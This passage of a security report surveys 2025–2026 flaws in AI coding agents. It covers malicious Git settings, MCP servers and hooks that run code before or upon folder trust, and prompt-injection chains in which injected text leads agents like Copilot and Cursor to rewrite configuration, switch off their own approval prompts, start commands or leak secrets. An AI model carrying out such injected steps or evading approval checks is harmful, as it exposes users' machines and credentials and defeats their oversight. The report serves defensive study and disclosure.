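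Git's developers considered the setting a feature and had no plans to change how Git treats it. Steven also described burying a repository among another project's files, and in October 2022 Git's developers added an option, off by default, that makes Git refuse to use such a repository. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, by grith, a company that sells a security tool for agents, tested the option against a folder with the malicious setting in its own `.git/config`, and the command still ran. Each program that calls Git in an unfamiliar folder therefore has to protect itself.

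Claude Code was known to have had one such flaw by September 2025. At startup, it ran a command that included the user's email address from the Git configuration. A malicious value in place of the address could execute code before the user accepted the trust prompt, according to *CVE-2025-59041 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.105.

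### Sonar's findings and the partial fix

*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports Nizry's research for the code-analysis company Sonar. Nizry logged every file that Claude Code read and every command it ran before showing the trust prompt. One command was `git status`. In a test project with its own `core.fsmonitor` helper, the helper ran before the user could answer the prompt.

Anthropic changed this in version 2.0.34, which no longer ran `git status` before the user accepted. Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found that five other Git commands still ran before that point. They looked up details such as the project's remote address, the user's email and the files changed in recent commits. None of them gave Nizry a direct way to use the old setting, so Nizry needed to find another setting that could start a program.

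Two attempts failed:

- Git can pass long output to a pager, a program that displays text one screen at a time, and a project can choose which program that is. Claude Code captured Git's output in memory, with no interactive terminal, so Git never started the pager.
- Git can also use an external program to compare versions of a file. The command that Claude Code ran asked only for file names and did not allow external programs.

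The third attempt succeeded. Git can verify the digital signatures on commits when it lists a project's history. The project's configuration can turn this on and specify which program does the checking. The attack needed a project with at least one signed commit, and Nizry used an existing public project. When Claude Code listed the history, Git ran the program specified in the configuration before the trust prompt appeared.

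The attempts failed because of how Claude Code happened to call Git. Claude Code had not blocked either setting, so a later change to those calls could have made the attempts succeed.

Nizry also found two ways to run commands through Claude Code's own project settings. One setting, `apiKeyHelper`, names a script that supplies the user's API key, and Claude Code ran that script at startup before asking about trust. Nizry could configure a hook to run just as early. Both were set in `.claude/settings.json`, which an ordinary clone copies, so they were easier to exploit than the Git settings. In September 2025 Anthropic had stopped the same file from approving MCP servers, but these two methods still worked until version 2.0.71, which also fixed the remaining Git problem. By 16 December 2025 Anthropic had patched everything that Nizry describes.

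### The Git flaw returns in 2.1.193

The Git fix did not last. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold Security found the startup behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, nearly eight months after version 2.0.34 had first removed it. Francisco Rosales of Manifold reported it on 26 June, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of another from the same day. Version 2.1.196 fixed it within three days of the report, by grith's count.

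The developer paddo, who writes about coding tools, read Anthropic's release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git, the setting or the trust prompt. paddo also tested Claude Code 2.1.259 by starting it in an untrusted folder with a harmless helper. The helper did not run, but it did when paddo ran `git status` manually in the same folder. The test used Claude Code's non-interactive mode, so it does not cover every way of starting the program.

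### GitSpawn: eight findings in seven agents

Manifold published eight findings in seven coding agents on 1 September 2026, under the name GitSpawn. Four of the findings still had no patch that day. The table shows how each vendor responded and any known later fixes.

| Agent | Affected versions | Vendor's response | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | 2.1.193 confirmed | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
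| Claude Code, cloud review | 2.1.252 confirmed | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Unpatched on 1 September; has required trust since October |
| Codex CLI | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Published three CVEs | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Not listed | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed |
| goose | All before 1.44.0 | Acknowledged (CVE-2026-72718) | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 confirmed | Accepted by Alibaba | Unpatched on 1 September |
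| Grok Build | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 confirmed | Closed as a duplicate | Unpatched on 1 September |
| Hermes Agent | 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 confirmed | No assessment after six contacts (CVE-2026-71963) | Unpatched on 1 September |

When the command ran depended on the agent. In Claude Code and Hermes, it ran before the user accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code, before the user had signed in. In goose, it ran when the user started a code review, before goose contacted the model. Manifold found the pattern in more agents than it named, so an agent missing from the table may still be vulnerable.

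Vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates, meaning somebody else had already found the same problem, and attackers could presumably find it too. xAI, the developer of Grok Build, matched Manifold's report to an earlier one that it had closed as "informative", a label for problems that a vendor doesn't consider security flaws. Grok Build was still vulnerable when Manifold retested it on 1 September. Newer versions of Grok Build, Qwen Code and Hermes may have fixed the flaw, but the versions in the table are unsafe to use on a folder from an unknown source.

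OpenAI's three CVEs credit three unrelated research groups, and each covers a different Git setting. CVE-2026-19592 covers `core.fsmonitor`, CVE-2026-19590 covers the setting that tells Git where to find its own hooks, and CVE-2026-19593 covers filters that Git applies to file contents. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits the filter flaw to Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs, who found it for Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate previously unknown flaws. To trigger it, the victim only had to open a malicious folder.

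OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) lists a severity of 7.3 out of 10 for the first Codex flaw, and GitHub gave the goose flaw 7.0 on a newer version of the scale. Both are below the critical range, which fits an attack that needs the victim to accept a folder and open it.

The second Claude Code finding took longer to resolve. It involved `ultrareview`, a command that sends a project to Anthropic's servers for review, and a Git setting that Manifold did not name. Manifold reported it on 15 July. According to Anthropic's changelog, the terminal version of the command began to require trust in the folder on 22 October, 99 days later. On 30 October, the version inside a Claude Code session began to check trust before running Git. Scripts can still skip the trust question by passing an explicit option.

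grith dates the fix earlier, to somewhere between versions 2.1.252 and 2.1.263, because the program file of 2.1.263 contains text that blanks `core.fsmonitor`. But the review command was vulnerable through a different setting, so this text does not show that Anthropic had closed that path. The October changes are clearer evidence.

Manifold had published a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent on 10 August, and exploiting that one required only that the user clone a repository. The flaw was in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a cloned repository could run any command before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even if the user had explicitly turned it on. Within three days of the flaw being reported, Cursor changed what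 happens before the trust prompt. It then closed the report as informative and published no advisory, so users had little chance of learning that they needed to update.

### Projects that avoided the trust prompt

In the cases so far, the agent acted before the user had agreed. Two further flaws in Claude Code let a project stop the trust prompt from appearing.

CVE-2026-33068 involved the permission mode, which determines how often Claude Code asks for approval. Versions before 2.1.53 read this mode from the settings files, including the project's own, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* explains that a project could select the mode that bypasses all permission checks, and Claude Code would then silently skip the trust prompt and start a very permissive session. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7*, which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, says this made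 it easier for a malicious project to get commands executed. This is less severe than immediate execution because the attacker may still need the model to issue the command.

Version 2.1.53 fixed this flaw. Projects could still select the bypass mode for users who accepted the prompt, until Anthropic made Claude Code ignore that value in project settings.

CVE-2026-40068 let an attacker make an unknown folder look like one the user already trusted. Git lets several working folders, called worktrees, share one repository, and a file named `commondir` in a worktree's Git data gives the location of the shared part. Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder belonged to a trusted project. According to Rapid7, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 accepted the location without checking it. An attacker could therefore put the path of a folder the victim had trusted in the file. Claude Code would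 then skip the trust prompt and immediately run the hooks in the attacker's project settings.

The attacker had to know or guess such a path, which is difficult when the target is a stranger but easier when it is a colleague or a company whose developers all use the same folder layout. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10, and version 2.1.84 fixed it.

### Why each fix left another way in

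Many of these fixes covered only the reported setting or command, not similar ones. After Anthropic delayed `git status`, Nizry used `git log`. After Anthropic stopped projects from approving their own MCP servers, the key helper and a hook still ran. The same thing happened with Codex, whose flaw with MCP definitions affected versions up to 0.23.0. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard found another Codex setting that ran commands in an untrusted folder. Mindgard's *OpenAI Codex CLI Notify Field Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains that this setting names a program for notifying the user, which Codex started when the agent finished a turn.

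Codex now skips an untrusted project's whole `.codex` configuration folder, including any settings OpenAI adds there later. But this doesn't block the malicious Git setting, which is in `.git/config`, a file Git reads by itself.

paddo blames the continuing Git flaws in Claude Code on Anthropic's choice of fix. Microsoft stopped Visual Studio Code from running Git at all in an untrusted folder. Anthropic, in paddo's account, removes dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git, so the developers have to know every setting that can start a program and remember to remove it from every call. `ultrareview` is paddo's main example. Anthropic added it in version 2.1.111, after the Sonar fix, and its Git calls lacked the full protection.

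grith is more favourable and concludes that Claude Code now blanks `core.fsmonitor` on every call. The evidence is text inside the program file, which shows that Claude Code can do this but not that every call does. paddo's explanation fits the history better, although Anthropic had also tried delaying Git until after the trust prompt, and that protection disappeared again by 2.1.193. A delay of this kind needs an automated test that opens a malicious folder before each release and checks that nothing runs.

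A trust check also protects only the commands that include it. `claude agents`, another way to start Claude Code, got a trust prompt only in version 2.1.225, according to the August 2026 release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.225*). In the same month, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (2026) reported that several of Claude Code's diff views had stopped using diff programs configured in the project. `ultrareview` needed separate changes for the terminal and for use inside a session.

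Microsoft's approach barely inconveniences the user, because an agent doesn't need to look up the current branch before the user has agreed to work in the folder. It also protects against Git settings that nobody has yet thought to abuse, provided that every command waits for the user's agreement and the project cannot influence whether the user is asked. It offers no protection once the user agrees, as Datadog Security Labs showed in its tests of trusted projects.

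## What does a developer authorise by trusting a folder?

Once a developer accepts the trust prompt, a project's hooks, MCP servers and environment settings can start programs with the developer's full permissions. Anthropic and the researchers who have studied this agree on what happens, but disagree about whether the developer has knowingly allowed it, and so about whether the vendors have anything to fix.

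### One keypress in four agents

Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI all started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, according to Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a study published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026. All four preselected the option to trust the folder, so the user only had to press Enter.

Utevsky looked most closely at Claude Code 2.1.129. The test project defined an MCP server and approved it, as in CVE-2025-59536. The fix for that flaw had made Claude Code wait for an answer to the trust prompt, but a project could still approve its own servers. Trusting the folder was therefore the user's only decision. The server started immediately, and Claude Code then showed its usual input line, with no sign that another program was running.

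An attacker's "server" can be any program, even one that offers the agent no tools. It can read the developer's login keys, cloud credentials and other projects, or keep a connection open to the attacker. The malicious code can also be in the server definition itself, as an argument to an ordinary program such as Node.js, so a reviewer who searches the project for suspicious scripts will find none.

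The prompts differed in how much they told the user:

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's prompt was the most informative, although the attacker chooses the names it lists. In one example, Utevsky names the malicious server `linter`, after a common type of tool that checks code for mistakes. The list shows users that something is about to start, but does little to help them decide whether it is safe.

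Gemini CLI also lets a developer work in a folder without trusting it. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the agent then does not connect to MCP servers, ignores the project's environment variable files and custom commands, and asks before it uses any tool. Trusting the folder lifts all these restrictions at once.

Utevsky compared the other three agents only after Anthropic had rejected the report on Claude Code. By then Utevsky saw the behaviour as a convention the vendors shared, which could not be reported to any one of them as a vulnerability. *TrustFall* therefore includes Anthropic's response but none from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

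### Anthropic's case for a single boundary

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. According to Utevsky, Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything a project configures, so a user who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including the MCP servers and the settings that approve them. By this reasoning, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because the server started before the user agreed, but the boundary works as designed in *TrustFall* because the user has already agreed.

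This position fits the purpose of project settings, which is to give a team the same configuration. According to Anthropic's security guidance, engineers keep the list of allowed MCP servers in source control. If a project could not supply working configuration, every team member would have to approve the same tools separately, and again on every new machine.

There is also a practical argument for letting a trusted project approve its own MCP servers, which is that the project already has many other ways to run code. It can define a hook, or its test suite can contain malicious code that runs when the developer asks the agent to run the tests. If Anthropic stopped projects from approving their own servers, an attacker could switch to one of these methods, and honest teams would lose a convenience. Extra approval prompts also have a drawback, since people who see many of them tend to stop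 reading them.

Finally, Claude Code's prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The truthful answer is no for a developer who has just downloaded a stranger's repository to check whether it is safe. On this view, a developer who answers yes has misjudged the project, and no software can prevent that.

### Whether developers know what they are accepting

Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but replies that users cannot consent to something the prompt doesn't describe. Utevsky argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, not letting that code run immediately with access to everything outside the folder.

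The current prompt does warn users that files may run. The wording that *TrustFall* quotes says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", so Utevsky overstates this part of the complaint by describing the prompt as no longer mentioning code execution. But the prompt omits that a program may start immediately, before the user has asked for anything, and that it can reach the whole machine. The word "here" suggests that access is limited to the folder.

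Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt was more specific. It warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it let the developer trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse. The second option suited developers who wanted help with unfamiliar code but did not need its tools.

The advisory reproduced in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* classed the wording of an earlier prompt, "Do you trust the files in this folder?", as a security flaw. The prompt did not properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. The current prompt mentions execution but still omits that it happens without further confirmation. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who look for such flaws professionally, had expected a second question before any command ran. They are only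 two people, and Utevsky did not test how ordinary users understand the prompt, but there is no obvious reason ordinary users would understand it better.

Anthropic's boundary is coherent, but its prompt describes it poorly. Anthropic could fix most of this, without making teams approve anything twice, by adding a sentence to tell users that programs from the project may start immediately with access to all their files. This would not help people who press Enter without reading, for whom the preselected answer matters more than the text.

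### Settings that a project may and may not change

Adversa also alleges that Claude Code restricts some settings while leaving more dangerous ones open to any project. Utevsky listed these in May 2026:

| Setting | What it does | Could a project set it? |
|---|---|---|
| `autoMode` | Changes the rules of the classifier that reviews actions | No |
| `useAutoModeDuringPlan` | Controls whether the classifier reviews commands while the agent is planning | No |
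| `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` | Skips the warning shown before approval prompts are turned off | No |
| `autoMemoryDirectory` | Chooses where Claude Code keeps its notes | No |
| `bypassPermissions` mode | Turns off approval prompts | Only if the user also accepted a red warning, which had "No, exit" preselected |
| `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, `enabledMcpjsonServers` | Approve the project's MCP servers | Yes |
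| `permissions.allow` | Approves particular tool calls in advance | Yes |

Utevsky mainly compares bypass mode with the settings that approve MCP servers. Claude Code showed a separate warning for bypass mode but not for the MCP settings. Both could do the same damage because both give access to everything the user can reach, but a malicious server is the more dependable attack because it runs without the model.

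Anthropic replied that the settings act on different parts of the product. It described the additional warning as defence in depth, an extra layer of protection whose absence elsewhere doesn't show that a boundary is missing. This answers the claim that there is a vulnerability, but doesn't explain why the extra warning guards against the less reliable attack.

The list's entry on `autoMemoryDirectory` conflicts with Anthropic's settings guide from July 2026. According to the guide, a project can set it once the user has trusted the project. Either this changed after May or the entry was wrong.

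The contrast is sharper now that Claude Code ignores the bypass mode in project settings. According to Anthropic's settings reference from November 2026, projects also cannot relabel the menu of models or remap the user's keys in Vim mode, an alternative set of keyboard commands. Anthropic's stated reason in both cases is that the setting could come from a repository. Yet a trusted project can still approve tool calls in advance and define hooks that run any command. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic also weighs how much teams need a setting, since many teams share hooks but hardly any need to remap their members' keys.

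It is less certain that a project can still approve its own MCP servers. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's `.mcp.json`. Utevsky's test project avoided that prompt by approving its own servers. Claude Code has had many releases since 2.1.129, so a team that depends on the prompt should test the version it uses. Utevsky published a harmless project for such tests, which opens the calculator if the attack works.

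### Codex's second review and the routes around it

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in separating trust in a folder from trust in the commands it contains, at least for hooks. Datadog Security Labs documents this in three versions of Codex. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began skipping every hook until the user had reviewed its exact definition, even in a trusted project. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

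OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that installing a plugin does not make its hooks trusted, so they need the same review. Codex skips the review for hooks that an administrator deploys, which it trusts by policy, and for runs started with an option to bypass it. OpenAI intends that option for automated jobs that have already checked their hooks in some other way.

Datadog's researchers found that a malicious project could get the same result without a hook. Codex starts a trusted project's local MCP servers immediately, so the project ran an arbitrary command at startup and the hook review never appeared.

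In Claude Code, which has no such review, the researchers used an environment setting. When a program runs `git` without giving its location, the operating system searches the folders listed in the PATH environment variable, in order. Project settings in Claude Code can change PATH. The researchers' test project put one of its own folders first in the list, and that folder contained a script named `git`. Claude Code ran this script when it called Git at startup. The script then passed the request to the real Git, and the session continued normally.

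Even if a vendor stopped projects from changing PATH, other environment variables would have similar effects. Some name a file that a command shell reads when it starts, and others change what Node.js or Python loads. As Datadog's researchers point out, any program can use a variable in a way that leads to code running, so a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete.

Anthropic has since narrowed this route on Windows. According to its release notes for 9 November 2026, Claude Code on Windows now skips relative folders in PATH, such as one inside the project, when it looks for programs like Git that it starts itself. Datadog ran its test on macOS, which the entry does not cover.

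These results count against part of Adversa's remedy. Utevsky recommends a separate prompt for MCP servers, with refusal as the default, and a ban on approving them from inside the project. That would stop the attack in *TrustFall* but would not cover Claude Code's hooks and environment settings, just as Codex's review of hooks did not cover its MCP servers. Asking about each route separately works only if the vendor knows all of them. Datadog advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, and to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. That comparison describes the choice more accurately than any of the four prompts.

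### What an approval should be tied to

Even a developer who reads everything carefully can approve only what the project contains at the time. The agent has to decide which later changes the approval covers.

Cursor once tied the approval of an MCP server to the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) call the resulting flaw MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*. In their demonstration for Check Point, the attacker adds a server with a harmless command to a shared repository. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the command and approves it. The attacker then replaces the command with a malicious one and keeps the name. When the colleague next updates or reopens the project, Cursor runs the new command without asking, and again every time the project opens.

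To exploit MCPoison, an attacker must be able to change a branch that the victim uses or edit the file on the victim's machine, and the victim must already have approved a server there. The threat therefore comes mainly from a dishonest colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. GCVE (2025), a catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning it in the release notes. According to Charikov and colleagues, any change to the configuration after the fix, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

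Codex uses a stricter check for its hooks than matching a name. When the user approves a hook, Codex stores a hash of its definition, a short value computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. If the hash no longer matches, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. The attack on Cursor would fail here because the attacker had to edit the command.

However, the hash covers only the hook's definition, not the scripts it runs. Suppose a developer reads a hook and the project script it runs, `check.py`, then approves the hook. If somebody later adds malicious code to `check.py`, the definition and its hash stay the same, so Codex runs the new code without asking for approval again. Datadog Security Labs notes this limit. Cursor's fix presumably has it too, since changing a script doesn't change the configuration of the server that runs it.

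An agent could also hash every script that a definition names. That would catch the change to `check.py`, but not changes to the other files and packages that a script loads. A command can even download its real program each time it starts, as Utevsky's example of a malicious server does, so what runs can change while the text on disk stays the same.

At the other extreme, an agent could tie trust to the exact version of the whole project. This would be easy to build, because Git already computes an identifier for each version from all the files it tracks. But the developer would have to renew trust after every update, several times a day on a busy team, and would soon do it without looking. A workable compromise is for the agent to ask again when its settings change or when a script that those settings run directly changes. This would still miss downloads and deeper dependencies, but it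 would have stopped MCPoison and would close the most obvious gap in Codex's review. None of the agents discussed here is known to ask again when those scripts change.

### Cursor's editor without a trust prompt

All of this assumes that the developer sees a trust prompt. Cursor is based on Visual Studio Code, whose Workspace Trust feature blocks automatic tasks until the user trusts the folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) reported that Cursor shipped with this feature turned off. A task in a project could therefore run without a prompt as soon as the developer opened the folder.

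Cursor had known about the risk for almost two years. Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* describes a public bug report from November 2023 that raised the same problem. The reply was that Workspace Trust was off by default but users could turn it on.

According to SOCRadar, Cursor explained in 2025 that turning on Workspace Trust disables AI-assisted coding and other important functions. It advised people who put security first to turn it on anyway, or to open suspicious repositories in a basic text editor. This is sound advice for a single suspicious folder, but people who followed it for every folder would lose the AI assistance they chose Cursor for. Gemini CLI's restricted mode suggests that an agent can remain useful in an untrusted folder if the vendor designs it to.

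Oasis Security's page, last updated on 1 May 2026, still describes Workspace Trust as off by default in Cursor's editor, although Oasis may not have retested it for that update. Cursor's command-line agent does have a trust prompt, according to Cursor's release notes and Utevsky's comparison. A developer who uses both may therefore be asked to trust a folder in the terminal but not when opening it in the editor. Until Cursor documents a different default, users should check that `security.workspace.trust.enabled` is on before opening an unfamiliar project.

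## How do ordinary editor features become dangerous once an agent can use them?

A project that was safe when the developer chose to trust it can become dangerous later, because the coding agent writes files in it, and the editor and the agent program treat some of those files as configuration. An attacker who gets text in front of the model, for instance through a web page or a chat message, may be able to make the agent write malicious settings into the project.

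The injected text first gets the model to write a particular file, which is the only step that depends on manipulating the model. The agent's file-writing tool then saves the file, often without the user's approval. Finally, the editor or the harness reads the new content and acts on it, for example by starting a program.

### Copilot switches off its own approval prompts

CVE-2025-53773 let GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security blog post by one of the flaw's finders, describes the discovery. The researcher noticed that Copilot's agent mode created and changed files in the open project without approval, saving each change to disk immediately instead of holding it for review. The researcher then looked for Visual Studio Code features that a project file could control and found `chat.tools.autoApprove`, an experimental setting included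 in the editor's ordinary release. Turning it on let Copilot run commands and browse the web without asking.

In the demonstration, the injected text was in a source file that the developer asked Copilot about. Copilot added the setting to the project's `.vscode/settings.json`. The change took effect at once, and Copilot ran a command that opened the calculator. The attack worked on Windows and macOS. A version with invisible text also worked several times but was much less reliable, and models often refused it.

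Copilot did have an approval prompt for commands. The prompt failed because nothing protected the setting that controlled it.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it, and at least two other researchers had found it independently. Microsoft fixed it in its August security update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation as of 13 August. The assessment came very soon after the fix, so it is little evidence about later attacks on people who had not updated.

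The researcher also told Microsoft that Copilot could write to other files, including the editor's task file and MCP server definitions. When developers use several agents in one project, one agent can rewrite another's configuration, such as its list of commands that need no approval.

### CurXecute and the rejected edit that ran anyway

In Cursor, an attacker didn't need to turn approvals off first. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes CVE-2025-54135, a flaw that the research group Aim Labs named CurXecute. Cursor started any new server in its MCP configuration file as soon as the entry appeared on disk, so adding an entry was enough to run a command.

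In Aim Labs' example, a developer has connected Cursor to Slack through a legitimate MCP server. An attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. When Cursor fetches the message, its text leads the agent to "improve" the MCP configuration by adding an entry. Cursor displayed this as a suggested edit that the developer could accept or reject, but it had already saved the edit and started the command in the new entry, so rejecting the edit came too late. In Aim Labs' test, the command only created an empty file.

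The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes the gap in approvals differently. According to it, Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot, as configuration files' names often do), but not before the agent created a new one. The attack therefore worked in any project that had no MCP file yet. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, calls the flaw a way to "directly execute code by adding it as a new MCP server".

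Aim Labs reported CurXecute on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers added a patch to their code the next day. Abu lists 1.3 as the first safe version, but GCVE lists 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer choice.

### Why permission to write was permission to run

Both vendors had treated writing a file as a minor risk and running a command as a serious one. This makes sense for most of what a coding agent writes, because a new function in a source file does nothing until somebody runs the program, and the developer can read it first.

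But a project folder also holds files that other programs act on automatically. An editor watches its settings file so that a new font size appears immediately, and it applies a new approval setting just as quickly. An agent can therefore do anything that those programs will do in response to the files it writes. For example, an agent that can write a file that makes Cursor start a process can start a process, regardless of its own permission rules for commands.

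Reviewing the agent's changes at the end of a task doesn't help, because the editor has already acted by then. Even a sandbox can fail this way. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on escapes in which a program outside the sandbox reads what the agent wrote inside it.

### IDEsaster

Copilot's approval setting and Cursor's MCP file were both part of the vendors' own AI features, and a vendor could protect a handful of such files. The security researcher Ari Marzouk examined the editor underneath those features and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. The name plays on IDE, short for integrated development environment, which is a code editor with tools for building and testing software.

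Over about six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in over ten products, 24 of which had received CVEs. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that he was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". At least one chain worked in every product, though the products may not have been equally exposed.

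The chains are "universal" because so many coding agents share an editor. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified versions of Visual Studio Code, and Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run inside it as extensions. Their models, prompts and approval rules differ, but the same editor code reads the project's settings. An attacker who finds a useful feature in that code can therefore reuse the same method across these products with little change. Junie, which runs in JetBrains' editors, and Zed, which has its own code, offer comparable features under other names.

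The editor feature is working as its designers intended, so Microsoft often has no bug to fix for everyone. Each vendor has to stop its own agent from misusing the feature.

Marzouk's post works through three cases. The table lists the products that each one affected.

| Editor feature | Products with a CVE | Also affected |
|---|---|---|
| Remote JSON schemas | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), Junie (CVE-2025-58335) | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
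| Editor settings | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012) | Claude Code |
| Multi-folder workspace files | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) | Claude Code |

### A schema download that leaks a secret

JSON is a common text format for structured data, and programmers use it for configuration. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema so it can underline mistakes and suggest field names.

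The attacker uses the injected text to make the agent read something sensitive, such as a file of passwords. The agent then writes a JSON file with a schema address that points to the attacker's server and includes the stolen text. The editor requests that address to get the schema, and the attacker reads the secret in the server's log. The attack works even if the server doesn't send a schema back.

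No command runs, so an approval prompt for commands would never appear. The agent doesn't use a web tool either, so a rule against contacting unknown sites would block nothing. According to Marzouk, the download could happen even while the editor was only showing the change for review, much as Cursor started a server the user had not yet accepted.

Before agents, this feature was a minor privacy concern. A stranger's JSON file could make the editor contact a server, but its author couldn't put the victim's secrets in the address without having access to them. An agent can read a secret and write a JSON file with that secret in the address in the same session.

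### A setting that names a program

Editors rely on many outside programs and store the locations of those programs in their settings. Visual Studio Code, for instance, can check PHP code for syntax errors by running the PHP program on the developer's machine, and a setting gives that program's location. JetBrains' editors have a similar setting for Git.

An agent under an attacker's influence can put malicious code in a file that the operating system already allows to run, then change the setting to point to that file. The editor runs the malicious code the next time it checks PHP code. The agent can trigger that check itself by creating a PHP file, so it only has to write three files to make the editor run the attacker's program.

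The attack on Copilot's approvals used the same settings file, but the model still had to issue a command afterwards. In this attack, the model only has to write the files. Blocking the approval setting alone would not have stopped it, because the dangerous value is a path to a program. Many settings accept such a path, and extensions add more such settings.

### Workspace files that reopened the route

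Vendors responded by protecting the settings file. Cursor, for example, fixed its version of the problem in 1.3.9. But Visual Studio Code can also read the same settings from a `.code-workspace` file, which lists the folders a developer has combined into one workspace and can contain settings for all of them.

An agent that could no longer write to `.vscode/settings.json` without approval could still get the same result by writing the same values to the workspace file. Cursor describes this flaw, CVE-2025-61590, as a bypass of the earlier one, and notes that the editor sometimes creates a workspace file automatically, so a developer may have one without knowing it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7. Roo Code followed the same sequence, protecting the `.vscode` folder in version 3.22.6 and workspace files in 3.26.0.

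These two attacks work only if the agent can write files without approval. Roo Code users had to turn this on. Several other products allowed it by default for files inside the project, so Marzouk could count the attacks as needing no user action. A developer who approved every edit by hand might have noticed a strange path in a settings file.

### Fixes, and a warning in the documentation

Most vendors changed their software, usually by requiring approval before the agent writes to particular configuration files. Anthropic dealt with all three cases in Claude Code by adding a security warning to its documentation. According to the warning, Claude Code might change configuration that Visual Studio Code then executes if it is allowed to edit files automatically in the editor, which could bypass the approval prompts for commands. Anthropic advised users to keep unfamiliar projects in the editor's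 Restricted Mode and to approve edits manually.

This position has some merit. Claude Code began as a terminal program, the features belong to other companies' editors, and Anthropic can't know about every editor a customer might have open. The warning was also accurate, whereas an approval prompt that appears to cover commands but doesn't is misleading. But people choose automatic edits to avoid being interrupted, and few of them will have read the page on editor security first. Other vendors showed that an agent can ask before editing a few sensitive files and edit the rest without asking. Claude Code's newer default, in which a classifier reviews actions, may catch some of these edits.

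GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin put more emphasis on the user. In his tests of Copilot Chat, which The Stack reported in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted injected text better than the other models but could still be tricked reliably. Stepankin hoped that better models would eventually need fewer confirmations, and thought users had to watch the agent's actions until then. Models have improved since, but in CurXecute even a watchful user saw the suggestion only after the command had run.

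### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web page it is building or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these tools under the name EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains the flaws using three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The vendors had relaxed their browsers' restrictions to make them useful to an agent, and each product's browser no longer enforced one of these rules.

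Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, collected the dates and the vendors' responses as of 30 October:

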